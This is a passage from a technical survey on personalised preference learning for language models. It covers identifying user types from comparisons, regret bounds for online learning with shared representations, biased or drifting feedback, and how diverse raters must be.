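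Asking each annotator the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from noise. Two different people disagree half the time whether users have a lasting even split, choose at random, or consider the options tied. One person asked twice also disagrees with themselves half the time if the choices are random, but never if the split is lasting. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate of disagreement between people minus the rate of self-disagreement equals τ/2, where τ is the variance across users of their average answer, with choices coded as +1 and −1. Detecting ties requires another option, such as letting annotators decline to choose.

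For two equally common types with reward gaps of 1 and −1, two randomly chosen people disagree 50% of the time, while one person asked the same question twice gives different answers 39% of the time. To distinguish this from pure noise with 95% confidence, their concentration bound requires about 3,100 repeated pairs and 12,300 single answers. A normal approximation gives about 240 repeated pairs. Annotators who repeat their first answer would spoil the test, as they would Aiyer and Shao's method, because noise would then look like lasting disagreement.

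### Why a third option helps

Suppose each user instead picks a favourite from A, B and C, with probability proportional to e^reward. In the first population, 24% of users pick B and 38% pick each of the others. In the second, 24% pick C. About 93 anonymous three-way choices are enough to tell the two populations apart with 95% confidence.

The difference between two and three options comes from the shape of the choice probabilities. When two options are about equally attractive, the logistic curve is nearly straight, so tastes that differ in opposite directions cancel in the average. With three equally attractive options, each has probability 1/3, and the probability curves upwards as one option improves, so the average over users depends on how widely their tastes vary as well as on their mean.

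Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem from econometrics to show that one choice per user can be enough to determine the whole distribution of θ. The theorem requires at least three options per choice, rewards that are linear in known features, and weights that are independent of which options the user sees. The options' features must also vary freely in a region around zero, and the distribution of weights must not have extremely heavy tails. The result assumes infinitely many users and gives no convergence rate. With thousands of features, the estimate could improve very slowly as the number of users grows.

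They tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, each of whom made one choice. As the theory predicts, EM-DPO's accuracy improved for the opposites when users had three options instead of two, rising from 51.5% to 58.4% for one and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other. It fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third personality. Models trained with the true types and much more data reached 76.0%, 77.3% and 71.0%, so the third option recovered only part of what the labels provide.

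### How much data identifies the types

Pairwise win rates determine the types in most populations that have exactly two. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves this for at least five items and all mixtures of two Bradley–Terry types except a set of measure zero. A mixture drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never be in that set. Four items are too few because they give only six win rates for seven unknowns, which are three free rewards for each type and one number for the types' shares. Five items give ten win rates for nine unknowns.

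The exceptions still matter, because mixtures close to them need very large amounts of data. Suppose 51% of users give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the other 49% give them 0, 1 and 2. A then beats B in 50.46% of comparisons, and B beats C equally often. If all users had the same rewards, those win rates would imply that A beats C 50.92% of the time, but in this population A beats C 50.76% of the time. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 380,000 comparisons of A with C, even if the other two win rates are known exactly.

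Older work studied full rankings under the Plackett–Luce model, in which a user picks a favourite as above, removes it, and picks again from the rest. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that with k types and at most 2k − 1 items, some different mixtures give every ranking the same probability. They point out that an earlier analysis had fitted four voting blocs to Irish voters' rankings of five candidates, so a different set of blocs might fit equally well. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) constructs similar counterexamples for partial rankings with 2k or more items, so having more items doesn't always make up for short rankings.

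The table lists what is enough in each case, where J is the number of items. All these results assume unlimited data of the stated kind.

| Data | What they determine | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous pairs | Two types, except a measure-zero set of mixtures | J ≥ 5 |
| Anonymous choices from three | Two types, with the same kind of exception | J ≥ 4 |
| Full rankings, one per user | Two types, with no exceptions | J ≥ 4 |
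| Full rankings, one per user | k types, except a measure-zero set | J ≥ 6 and k ≤ ⌊(J − 2)/2⌋! |
| One choice from three or more per user | Any distribution of linear rewards | Features vary freely around zero |
| Two answers to one question per user | How much disagreement lasts, but not the types | Answers independent given the type |
| Many pairs per user | That user's own weights | At least d pairs with independent feature differences |

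The factorial condition allows two types with six items, six types with eight items, and 24 types with ten items. The result in the last row, from Chidambaram and colleagues, assumes that the user's choice probability on each pair is known, so applying it in practice takes many more than d comparisons.

### Users who fit no type

Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that preferences probably lie on a continuum and that discrete types are an approximation. A close approximation requires many types when users differ in several ways. If users' weights are spread over r dimensions, halving the typical distance between a user and the nearest type takes about 2^r times as many types, or 32 times as many when r = 5. A shared representation handles such a population better because it learns r numbers per user, however finely tastes vary.

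The assignment probabilities don't reveal this problem. A user halfway between two equally common types is indifferent on every disputed pair. With g = 1, each of this user's disputed answers moves the log odds up or down by 1 at random, and these steps accumulate. After 100 disputed answers, there is a 76% chance that the system assigns more than 95% probability to one type or the other, and after 1,000 the chance is 92%. More data therefore increases the system's confidence in an arbitrary assignment. EM-DPO's probabilities have the same defect, because the method also assumes that one of the types is correct. A pooled model fitted to both types would suit this user better than either type's own model.

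Answers that were not used to assign the user to a type can reveal the error. On pairs where the types disagree, a true member of a type chooses that type's preferred option 73% of the time, while a user midway between the types does so 50% of the time. Distinguishing the two at two standard errors takes about 19 held-out answers on such pairs, or about 95 held-out comparisons in total if the types disagree on 20% of pairs.

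Real annotators may not form clear types. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) split 21 annotators of Reddit summaries into two groups by their learned preferences. The two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, against 52.1% for a single pooled model. All three results are close to chance, so the experiment can't show whether the groups were poorly separated or the reward models had learned too little about any annotator's preferences.

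## How estimation error adds up over rounds

Unlike a learner with a fixed dataset, an online system serves people while it learns, so each error immediately makes some user worse off. It also chooses which responses to compare, so it can collect the comparisons it lacks. Its total regret depends on how quickly those comparisons reduce the error.

### Optimism with one user type

Suppose first that all users have the same weights θ*. In each round the system shows two responses, a₁ and a₂, and the user picks one. Let x_t be the difference between their feature vectors in round t, and let

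G_t = I + Σ_{i<t} x_i x_iᵀ.

This matrix does the same job as Σ in the single-user analysis, but it sums over comparisons instead of averaging, so it grows as data arrive. With high probability the true weights satisfy

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{G_t} ≤ ρ,

where the radius ρ is of order √(d log T)/γ. The factor log T appears because the guarantee has to hold in every round, although earlier answers influenced which pairs the learner compared later. For two responses whose features differ by x, the estimated reward gap is then wrong by at most ρ‖x‖_{G_t⁻¹}, which is the width of the confidence set in the direction x.

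Offline, the learner protected itself by judging each policy at its worst plausible value. Online, that rule can trap it. A pessimistic learner avoids responses it knows little about, so it may never collect the comparison that would show one of them to be good. Optimism reverses the rule and gives uncertain responses the benefit of the doubt. In the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, a₁ is the response with the highest estimated reward, and a₂ is the response with the highest score

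⟨θ̂, φ(a) − φ(a₁)⟩ + ρ‖φ(a) − φ(a₁)‖_{G_t⁻¹},

which is the largest plausible advantage of a over a₁.

Let w_t = ‖x_t‖_{G_t⁻¹}, and let a* be the best response. The score of a* is at least its true advantage over a₁, and a₂ has the highest score, so R(a*) − R(a₁) is at most the score of a₂. That score is at most ρw_t, because a₂'s estimated reward is no higher than a₁'s. The score of a₂ also exceeds its true advantage over a₁ by at most 2ρw_t, so R(a*) − R(a₂) ≤ 2ρw_t. The regret in round t adds the gaps for both displayed responses, so it is at most 3ρw_t.

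The system can lose a lot in a round only if it was very uncertain about the pair it showed, and comparing such a pair reduces the uncertainty most. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the same argument for numerical rewards, where the width of the confidence interval at the chosen action bounds the loss.

### Why the widths add up to √T

The elliptical potential lemma limits how often the learner can be very uncertain. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) proves it with determinants. Adding one comparison to G_t multiplies its determinant by 1 + w_t². Taking logarithms and summing over rounds gives

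Σ_t log(1 + w_t²) = log det G_{T+1} ≤ d·log(1 + T/d),

if feature differences have length at most 1. The inequality holds because the eigenvalues of G_{T+1} sum to at most d + T, and their product is largest when they are all equal. Since w_t is at most 1, w_t² is at most 2·log(1 + w_t²), and so

Σ_t w_t² ≤ 2d·log(1 + T/d).

Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the bound on the squared widths gives Σ_t w_t ≤ √(2dT·log(1 + T/d)). With d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the squared widths sum to at most about 230 and the widths to at most about 15,200, or an average of about 0.015 per round.

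A special case shows where the square root comes from. If the learner tests d perpendicular directions equally often, each has had t/d comparisons by round t, so the width in each direction is about √(d/t). Summing this over T rounds gives about 2√(dT).

Multiplying the sum of the widths by 3ρ gives regret of order d√T/γ, up to logarithmic factors. One factor of √d comes from the widths and the other from the radius. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) shows that the Cauchy–Schwarz step is tight even with one feature, so this style of proof cannot remove every logarithmic factor.

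The constants can make the bound too large to be useful. With d = 10, δ = 0.01 and a largest reward gap of 2, ρ is about 106, and the full bound on regret after a million rounds is 4.8 million. This guarantees nothing, because showing the two worst responses in every round would give a regret of only 4 million. After 100 million rounds, the bound is 67 million, below the maximum possible regret of 400 million. The figures below omit the constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for comparing arrangements.

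The argument also works only if users state their choices. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) study conversations in which the system gets only indirect signals, such as follow-up questions, whose meaning differs between users. They prove regret of order T^(3/4). At a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 31,600, while √T is 1,000.

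### Adding up over observed types

Now suppose there are M user types and the system observes which one is asking. If it learns about each type separately and sees type m in T_m rounds, that type costs about d√T_m. By Cauchy–Schwarz again,

Σ_m d√T_m ≤ d√(M·Σ_m T_m) = d√(MT).

The two sides are equal when all types have the same traffic, and unequal traffic lowers the total, though not necessarily for everyone. With d = 10, a million rounds and equal traffic:

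| Types | Rounds per type | Regret per type | Total regret | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 4,472 | 22,400 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

Total regret is ten times as high with 100 types as with one, because each type's learner starts with no data and a larger share of its rounds falls in the early phase, when its estimates are uncertain.

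Merging the types avoids this extra regret but brings back the permanent bias of pooling. If this bias adds an average of b to the regret each round, merging leads to a total regret of 10,000 + 1,000,000b over a million rounds, which is less than 100,000 only if b is below 0.09. Over 100 million rounds, b has to be below 0.009, so smaller differences between users become worth learning separately the longer a system runs.

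### What shared structure saves

Users who differ may still share a representation, as in the low-rank model. Most online results for this case come from multi-task linear bandits, in which each user is a task and the feedback is a numerical reward, not a comparison. These papers usually count rounds per task, so we restate their bounds below in terms of T, the total number of rounds over all M users.

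*Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (2021) applies optimism to all users at once. In each step, its algorithm searches the low-rank weight matrices that fit the data and picks the responses with the highest plausible total reward. Its regret is of order √(drMT) + d√(rT), where the second term comes from learning the representation. In *Nearly Minimax Algorithms for Linear Bandits with Shared Representation*, Yang, Lei and colleagues (2022) reduce the first term to r√(MT) by using a more efficient estimator of the representation. That matches the known lower bound up to logarithms, and it holds whether the system serves the users at the same time or one after another.

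| What users share | Order of regret | d = 10, r = 2, M = 100, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | d√(MT) | 100,000 |
| r dimensions (*Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL*) | √(drMT) + d√(rT) | 59,000 |
| r dimensions (Yang and colleagues) | d√(rT) + r√(MT) | 34,000 |
| Five known types | d√(5T) | 22,000 |
| One reward function | d√T | 10,000 |

The reduction is larger with realistic numbers of features. With d = 4,096, r = 5 and 1,000 users, Yang and colleagues' bound is about one-fourteenth of the bound for separate learning. Nearly all of their bound comes from learning the representation.

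Cella and Pacreau (2022), in *Multi-task Representation Learning with Stochastic Linear Bandits*, study options that arrive at random, where a greedy learner can do well without optimism. Their learner penalises high-rank weight matrices, so r doesn't have to be specified in advance. Its regret is of order √(rMT) + √(rdT), compared with √(dMT) for learning each user separately. In the example, these are 18,600 and 31,600. Once there are more users than features, the regret is comparable to that of a learner given the representation from the start.

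Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *RepUCB*, state a total regret bound of order √(drT), which is about 4,500 in the example. This is below the lower bound of 34,000 that Yang and colleagues match. The ratio between the two grows with both d and M, so constant factors can't explain the gap. The smaller bound must depend on conditions that exclude the hardest problems in the usual class.

### When the system also has to find the types

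If users fall into k unlabeled types, the system has to group them while serving them. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues starts with a graph linking every pair of users. When a user arrives, the algorithm fits one set of weights to the comparisons of everyone still connected to that user and chooses two responses optimistically. It then updates a separate estimate from this user's own comparisons and cuts the link to any other user whose estimate differs from it by more than the uncertainty in the two estimates.

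The total regret is of order

M·(d/(γ²λΔ²) + 1/λ²)·log T + d√(kT)/γ.

Here Δ is the smallest distance between two types' weight vectors, and λ measures how much the available options vary in every direction of feature space. The first term comes from finding the types and grows in proportion to the number of users, because each user must supply enough comparisons to distinguish them from the others. The second term comes from learning k reward functions as if the types were known.

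Wang and colleagues keep only the second term in their main result, since √T eventually outgrows log T. With 200 users, 20 features and five types, as in one of their simulations, λ is at most 1/20 if feature vectors have length at most 1. Even with λ = 1/20, Δ = 1, a largest reward gap of 2 and the remaining constants set to 1, the first term is about 100 million after a million rounds and the second about 430,000. The second term overtakes the first only after some 200 billion rounds, or a billion per user.

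Finding the types must add far less regret than the bound suggests, because in the simulations clustering clearly beat separate learning, and did better with two types than with five. The bound still reflects a real problem, since until the algorithm cuts enough links, a member of a small type receives responses based mostly on other people's preferences. If tastes vary continuously, Δ is close to zero and the first term is too large to give a useful bound.

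The proof also assumes that every user is equally likely to arrive in each round. Wang and colleagues note that it extends to other patterns of arrival, with a bound that depends on how often the rarest user arrives.

### Preference error and reward error

A system can be uncertain about how much a user cares about each quality and about how much of each quality an option has. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) bounds the regret from each source of uncertainty separately. In the paper's setting, an option such as a hotel has r unknown scores for qualities such as price and cleanliness, and these scores are the same for all users. A user's reward is the sum of the scores, weighted by that user's personal weights. Before each choice, the user names some priorities in order, as in a request for a "cheap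 and clean hotel".

Cao and colleagues model these rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, in which adding the same constant to all of a user's weights does not change the probability of any ranking but can change which option is best. Suppose hotel X scores 0.9 on price and 0.1 on cleanliness, and hotel Y scores 0.5 and 0.8. A user with weights (1, 0) values X at 0.9 and Y at 0.5. A user with weights (3, 2) is equally likely to give any particular ranking of priorities, but values X at 2.9 and Y at 3.1. A learner that estimates preferences only from these rankings therefore has regret proportional to T for some users.

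Their algorithm also uses numerical feedback: after each choice, the system observes the option's score on every quality and the user's overall rating. Suppose there are K options, users name q qualities per request on average, and no weight exceeds B. Over T rounds with one user, the two parts of the regret are then of order

- preference error: (√(r³/q) + B·r^(3/2))·√(T log T)
- reward error: B·r^(3/2)·√(KT log T)

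The total is smaller than an earlier algorithm's by a factor of √(log T), about 3.7 at a million rounds. But reward error makes up most of the total when there are many options. With six qualities and 62 hotels, as in one of the experiments, and with B and the other constants set to 1, naming all six qualities instead of one lowers the total by only 6%.

For M users, Cao and colleagues multiply the bound for one user by M. That is probably too pessimistic for the reward error, since the algorithm pools everyone's observations of the hotels. A direct count suggests that the total reward error is of order √(KMT) instead of M√(KT), a reduction by a factor of about three with ten users. Pooling doesn't reduce the preference error in the same way, because one user's weights need not resemble another's.

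A language model that turns requests into rankings will sometimes misread a request. If it scrambles a fraction ε of the rankings, the regret gains a term of order √(εT)·log T. This term still grows more slowly than T, because the users' ratings remain reliable and the algorithm can rely more on them. Once about half the rankings are scrambled, no method can recover the weights from the rankings alone.

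### A logarithmic bound that counts something else

*Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that grows only as log² T. The system uses automated scores for r attributes of each response, such as correctness and clarity. Each comparison shows a trade that the user accepted, such as a little less clarity for much more correctness. If a user's reward is a weighted sum of the attributes and their choices contain no noise, they must also accept any combination of trades they accepted before. These combinations form a cone. One response dominates another if the change in scores from the second to the first lies inside the cone.

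The system discards a response when it is confident that another candidate dominates it, then asks the user to compare two of the remaining responses whose order the past trades don't settle. The theorem bounds the number of rounds in which a chosen response was in fact dominated. Such a mistake can happen only when the system's uncertainty about the scores is at least a fixed margin, so the squared widths in those rounds cannot be small. The elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of the squared widths, and therefore the number of mistakes.

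This argument relies on two strong assumptions. In every round, every dominated response must have a competitor that beats it by at least a margin Δ in every relevant direction. The pair the system shows must also be informative about that competitor, up to a constant factor. With ten features, five attributes, a margin of 0.1, noise of 0.1 in the scores and the other constants set to 1, the bound is about 1.9 million mistakes in the first million rounds, which is uninformative because it exceeds the number of rounds. Over a billion rounds, the bound is about 4 million mistakes, or 0.4% of rounds.

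Users can lose reward even when the count is zero. If one response is more accurate and another is clearer, neither may dominate, and the system can keep choosing the one the user likes less. The count also measures each choice against the cone the system has learned so far. If a user's inconsistent answers have distorted that cone, the system can avoid every response the cone rules out and still miss what the user wants. The result is good evidence that the system stops wasting questions, but it is not comparable to a bound on lost reward.

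### Logarithmic regret from a KL penalty

Bounds on value itself can also grow logarithmically if the objective includes the usual penalty for drifting from the initial model. Let π₀ be the initial model, and let the value of a policy be

Q(π) = E[R(s,a)] − (1/η)·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. The best policy under this objective is π*(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s)·e^(ηR(s,a)). It raises the probability of better responses smoothly instead of always giving the best one.

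Without the penalty, a tiny error in a reward can switch the policy from one response to another, whereas with it a small error shifts the probabilities only slightly. Near the optimum, a slight shift causes almost no loss. A policy's loss relative to the optimal policy π* is exactly KL(π ‖ π*)/η. If the policy comes from an estimated reward R̂, this loss is about η/2 times the variance of R̂ − R, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

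Each round's regret is therefore proportional to the squared width. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the squared widths by 2d·log(1 + T/d), without the Cauchy–Schwarz step that produced √T. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves regret of order η·d_R·log(N_R·T) for an optimistic learner, where N_R is the number of candidate reward functions and d_R measures the complexity of the class. For linear rewards, this is of order ηd² up to logarithmic factors.

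Splitting users into types increases regret by a larger factor under this criterion. If the regret for one type is ηd²·log T, with d = 10 and η = 1, a single type has regret of about 1,400 after a million rounds. A hundred types with 10,000 rounds each have regret of about 920 per type, or 92,000 in total. Logarithmic regret falls slowly as the number of rounds per type decreases, so the total grows almost in proportion to the number of types. At 100 types, the total is only slightly below the 100,000 from the √T bound.

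Regularised regret leaves out the reward users lose because of the penalty. Matching the benchmark π* counts as zero regret, even though π* can be much worse for a user than the best response. Suppose a user values B one unit above A, but the initial model gives B only 1% of the time. With η = 1, π* gives B 2.7% of the time, so the user loses 0.97 per round indefinitely while the regularised regret is zero. Users who want what the initial model already tends to produce lose far less.

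Increasing η weakens the penalty and reduces this loss, which is at most log(1/π₀(a*|s))/η per round, but it also raises the regret bound proportionally. Balancing the two over T rounds requires η to grow like √T, and the total loss in reward is then of order √T again.

The same limit appears when counting samples. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove that some problems require on the order of

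min(η/ε, 1/ε²)·log N_R

samples to reach error ε. The faster rate applies only when ε is smaller than 1/η, so a learner with a weak penalty gains nothing at ordinary levels of accuracy.

### Sources with a persistent bias

The errors discussed so far come from limited data, but bias in the feedback doesn't shrink as rounds accumulate. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, assume one ideal objective and M sources of feedback, such as annotators or automated judges. In each round, all the sources compare the same pair of outputs. A source may deviate from the ideal choice probabilities, but its deviations over all T rounds sum to at most ω. Regret measures the gap between how often an ideal judge would prefer the best policy's output to a reference output and how often it would prefer the system's output to that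 reference.

Their algorithm has regret of order √(T/M) + ω, ignoring factors that depend on the dimension and the regret from learning how the environment responds. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of √(T/M) and ω, up to logarithmic factors. With a million rounds, going from one source to 100 cuts √(T/M) from 1,000 to 100. But if each source is off by one percentage point in every round, ω is 10,000. With 100 sources, the two terms are equal when ω = 100, an average deviation of a hundredth of a percentage point. Above that, adding more sources barely improves the guarantee.

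The proof of the lower bound uses two actions, one of which is better by ω/T in the ideal choice probabilities. Every source answers at random, so its answers don't show which action is better. A source deviates from the ideal by ω/T only in rounds where the system takes the better action, so it stays within its budget. Any algorithm takes the worse action about half the time, for a total regret of ω/2, however many sources there are.

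Averaging the sources does not help in the worst case, because the average can be as biased as each source. If 100 annotators have independent biases of about ten percentage points in either direction, the average is off by only about one point. But if all of them favour long answers by ten points, the average does too, and adding more annotators makes the estimate more precise without reducing this bias.

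Shi and colleagues show that an ordinary optimistic learner that ignores the bias, with a confidence set sized only for random noise, can have regret of order ω√T. At ω = 100, that is 100,000 after a million rounds, compared with about 200 for the better algorithm with 100 sources. The bias pushes the true preferences out of the confidence set, and the learner then keeps relying on a wrong estimate. The better algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it was very uncertain about, because biased answers do the most damage there. It needs an upper limit on ω in advance and has no useful guarantee if the true value is higher.

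This framework treats all disagreement as error. If two groups of users legitimately want different things, each deviates from any single objective by a roughly constant amount in every round, so ω grows in proportion to T and the bound becomes vacuous. Shi and colleagues leave users with different objectives to future work.

### Preferences that drift

Preferences can also change while the system is learning them. The matrix G_t only grows, so the confidence set keeps shrinking around users' old preferences. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proves that a reward model frozen before a change accumulates regret in proportion to time. If 10% of users reverse their preferences and lose 0.5 in each later round, regret grows by at least 50,000 per million rounds.

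When preferences change over time, a common remedy is to learn only from the last W rounds. For one user type, the estimation error is then about d/√W. If rewards move by v per round, the oldest data in the window are out of date by vW. With d = 10 and v = 0.00001, the sum of these two errors is smallest at W ≈ 6,300, where it is about 0.19. As long as preferences keep moving at that speed, no choice of W brings the loss below this level, so regret grows in proportion to T. If a type has only 1% of the traffic, its preferences move 100 times as far between its rounds. The minimum loss grows with the cube root of that speed, so for this type it is about 0.88.

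Discarding all old data is wasteful if only some preferences have changed. Someone who now wants longer answers may still care as much about accuracy. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's algorithm tracks how well it predicts each user's ratings. After a surprisingly bad prediction, it restores uncertainty only in the feature direction of the response it misjudged, and explores more with that user until its predictions improve.

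Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy bound the regret by a sum of three parts. Each user whose preferences changed contributes about √(d·T_m·log T), where T_m is the number of rounds with that user, and detecting the changes adds a small term. Each user whose preferences stayed the same contributes twice their remaining prediction error in every round. They call this part negligible for users whom the model fits well, but the theorem does not guarantee that the error falls to zero. An error that stays at 0.01 adds 10,000 over 500,000 rounds. The part for changed users is also too large to be informative in their own example. They calculate it as about 161,000 over 50,000 interactions, but the regret cannot exceed 50,000 because each interaction can lose at most 1.

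They further argue that no fixed rate of exploration suits both stable and changing preferences, since constant exploration would give stable users regret proportional to T. Their proof gives an upper bound on that regret, but the argument requires a lower bound. In the linear model above, the widths shrink like √(d/t) when preferences are stable, so exploring by a fixed multiple of the width adds only about √(dT) regret. The conflict does occur for a learner that keeps forgetting, because its widths never shrink to zero.

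Experiments support adapting to changes in users' preferences. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy simulated such changes with PRISM users and had each method choose among responses from 21 language models. Methods that stopped learning before the change scored 0.480 on average, lower than the 0.537 from choosing at random. Their algorithm did 4 percentage points better than one that kept learning without deliberate exploration, and matched it when preferences were stable.

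## How diverse the users must be

The guarantees for a shared representation assume user diversity, meaning that the users' weights together vary in every direction of the representation. A comparison gives information only about qualities the rater cares about. If no rater cares about humour, no number of comparisons will show which features make a response humorous.

### Why disagreement helps

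Suppose there are two shared qualities, simplicity and technical detail, and every user has weights (1, 1), so everyone's reward is the sum of the two. Their comparisons determine that sum, but not which features make a response simple and which make it detailed. If half the users instead have weights (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), each half's comparisons reveal one quality by itself.

Users can disagree strongly and still fail to satisfy the condition. If half have weights (1, 0) and the rest have (−1, 0), they want opposite responses, but a learner can't infer anything about technical detail from their choices. When r = 1, there is only one direction to learn, so users satisfy the condition even if they all have the same nonzero weight.

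If none of the users who supplied the data care about a direction, the developers could reduce r by one without harming them, because their rewards don't depend on that direction. But a newcomer who does care about it is harmed, because the frozen representation leaves it out.

### Measuring the weakest direction

Let W be the r × M matrix whose columns are the users' weights α_m, and let

H = WWᵀ/M = avg_m α_m α_mᵀ.

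For any unit vector v, vᵀHv is the users' average squared weight in that direction. Its smallest value, ν, is the smallest eigenvalue of H, and the smallest singular value of W is √(Mν). If ν is zero, there is a direction in which every user has zero weight, which is always the case with fewer than r users.

Zhong and colleagues assume that ν is positive and that the largest eigenvalue of H is at most a constant times ν. If all weights have length 1, the eigenvalues sum to 1, so the largest is at least 1/r and ν must be at least a constant fraction of 1/r. Park and colleagues assume this directly by requiring the squared smallest singular value of W to be at least of order M/r. Under both assumptions, every direction therefore has a roughly equal share of the users' total weight, but not every pair of users has to differ.

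Because their representation can be a neural network, Park and colleagues also assume that if two representations give a diverse set of users nearly the same rewards on average, they are nearly identical on every response, up to a rotation. They prove this for linear representations when the feature distribution is not degenerate. It is a strong assumption for neural networks, which can agree on typical responses and differ on rare ones. Under this assumption, the squared error of the learned representation is at most of order r·log(N/δ)/(Mn). The factor r comes from the diversity assumption and would become 1/ν if the weakest direction had less than an equal share.

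### When few users care about a quality

Suppose r = 5 and a share p of users care only about the fifth direction, while everyone else's weights are spread evenly over the other four. When p is at most 20%, ν equals p. The proof by Zhong and colleagues divides the total squared error by Mν to bound the error in the subspace. Putting ν = p into that step gives each user a squared error of at most order

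((r + dr·log d/M)/p + log(M/δ))/n.

When p = 1/r = 20%, this is the earlier low-rank bound. As p falls, the main term grows like 1/p, so halving the share of users who care about a quality roughly doubles the number of comparisons the bound requires from everyone.

That bound must hold for the worst-off user, so it overstates the effect on the others. Counting unknowns gives a better idea of how the error differs between users. The fifth direction has d unknown entries, and only the pM users who care about it provide information about them. The squared error for those users is therefore about (d/(pM) + r)/n. For everyone else, it is about (4d/((1 − p)M) + r)/n. The table shows each squared error multiplied by n, using d = 4,096, M = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, with constants set to 1.

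| Share p who care about the fifth direction | Bound for every user | Count for users who care | Count for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 888 | 25 | 25 |
| 10% | 1,770 | 46 | 23 |
| 5% | 3,520 | 87 | 22 |
| 1% | 17,500 | 415 | 22 |
| 0.1% (one user) | 175,000 | 4,100 | 21 |

The figure for a separate model is about 4,100 comparisons. The bound for the shared model exceeds this when p is below about 4%, but the direct count never does. A user whose taste nobody shares needs about as many comparisons with the shared model as with a separate one, while everyone else still benefits from the shared model.

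The average over users doesn't show this difference. In the direct count it stays at about 25 for every p, and the bound that Zhong and colleagues prove on the total squared error doesn't depend on p either. Their theorem assumes diversity, but its proof never uses that assumption. Diversity is needed to turn a good average into a guarantee for each user.

Random recruitment can also miss rare tastes. If 1% of the population has a taste, a random sample of 100 raters has a 37% chance of including nobody with it, and it takes about 300 raters to reduce that chance to 5%. Developers who know which people have the taste can recruit more of them. Raising this group's share of the raters from 1% to 20% would reduce the bound in the table from 17,500 to 888.

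### Why a fixed gap permits constant regret

A system can choose the right response without knowing the exact rewards. Kang uses this to ask when a personalised system can stop making mistakes altogether, partly because experiments have given conflicting results on whether personalisation helps. Kang calls regret that counts only the top-ranked response "temperature-zero regret", because a policy at temperature zero, with no drift penalty, always gives that response.

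A small example shows how this regret can stay bounded. One user compares A and B once per round, and A's reward is higher by g. In each round the system recommends whichever response has won more often so far, tossing a coin when they are tied. The probability of a wrong recommendation falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the expected number of wrong recommendations is finite even if the system runs forever. The total expected regret is

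g / (2·tanh²(g/2)),

which is 2.3 for g = 1, about 20 for g = 0.1 and about 200 for g = 0.01.

For small gaps this is close to 2/g, so no single constant covers every gap. Over T rounds, the hardest gap is of order 1/√T and gives regret of order √T. Constant regret requires the gap to stay fixed as T grows, so it is consistent with the √T bounds for online learning.

Kang imposes two conditions, compactness and a gap condition, on the set of models the learner considers possible. Compactness roughly means that the allowed representations and user weights form closed, bounded sets, and that rewards change continuously with them. The gap condition requires that, under every model in the set, each user's best response to almost every prompt beats all the others by at least a fixed Δ.

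Together these conditions leave only finitely many ways to recommend responses. If two models' rewards differ by less than Δ/2 everywhere, they rank the same response first, because differences that small can't close a gap of Δ. A compact set can't contain infinitely many models that are all at least Δ/2 apart. So when one model is true and the system uses another, the expected loss per round is either zero or at least some positive constant. Once the learner has ruled out the models that recommend wrong responses, it makes no more mistakes and can stop refining its estimates.

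The gap condition is more restrictive than it looks. If the reward difference between A and B can be any number from −1 to 1, the possible models include a tie, which the condition forbids. The learner must therefore know in advance that differences between −Δ and Δ are impossible. Kang defends the condition on the grounds that people often can't judge close comparisons reliably. But that is a reason to ignore small losses, and it doesn't show that users' rewards are separated by a gap.

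### Kang's condition and theorems

Kang's diversity condition considers only errors that would change a recommendation. Take a true model and an alternative with nearly the same user weights but a different representation, and suppose that using the alternative would cost users something. Let Δφ(s,a) be the difference between the two representations of a response, after subtracting each representation's average under the initial model. The diversity quantity is

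E[Δφ(s,a)ᵀ H Δφ(s,a)],

where the average is over prompts and the initial model's responses. The condition holds if this quantity stays above some positive number for all such pairs of models, however close their user weights are. A sufficient condition is that H has full rank under every model in the set, so that no direction goes unweighted.

The greedy online learner fits the representation and all users' weights by maximum likelihood, then samples the responses for the next comparison from the initial model's distribution, reweighted towards higher estimated rewards. Because the penalty stays fixed, every response keeps at least a fixed fraction of its initial probability, so the learner keeps collecting information about every response without deliberately exploring.

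Under compactness, the gap condition and diversity, Kang proves that the expected regret has an upper limit that doesn't depend on T. Let Γ be a positive lower bound on how much worse any model that makes costly mistakes predicts choices than the true model does, measured in average log-likelihood. For pairwise comparisons the limit is

D_max · (1 + ⌈log(2N)/c⌉ + 1/(e^c − 1)), with c = Γ²e^(−8ηB)/(128(log 2 + 2B)²).

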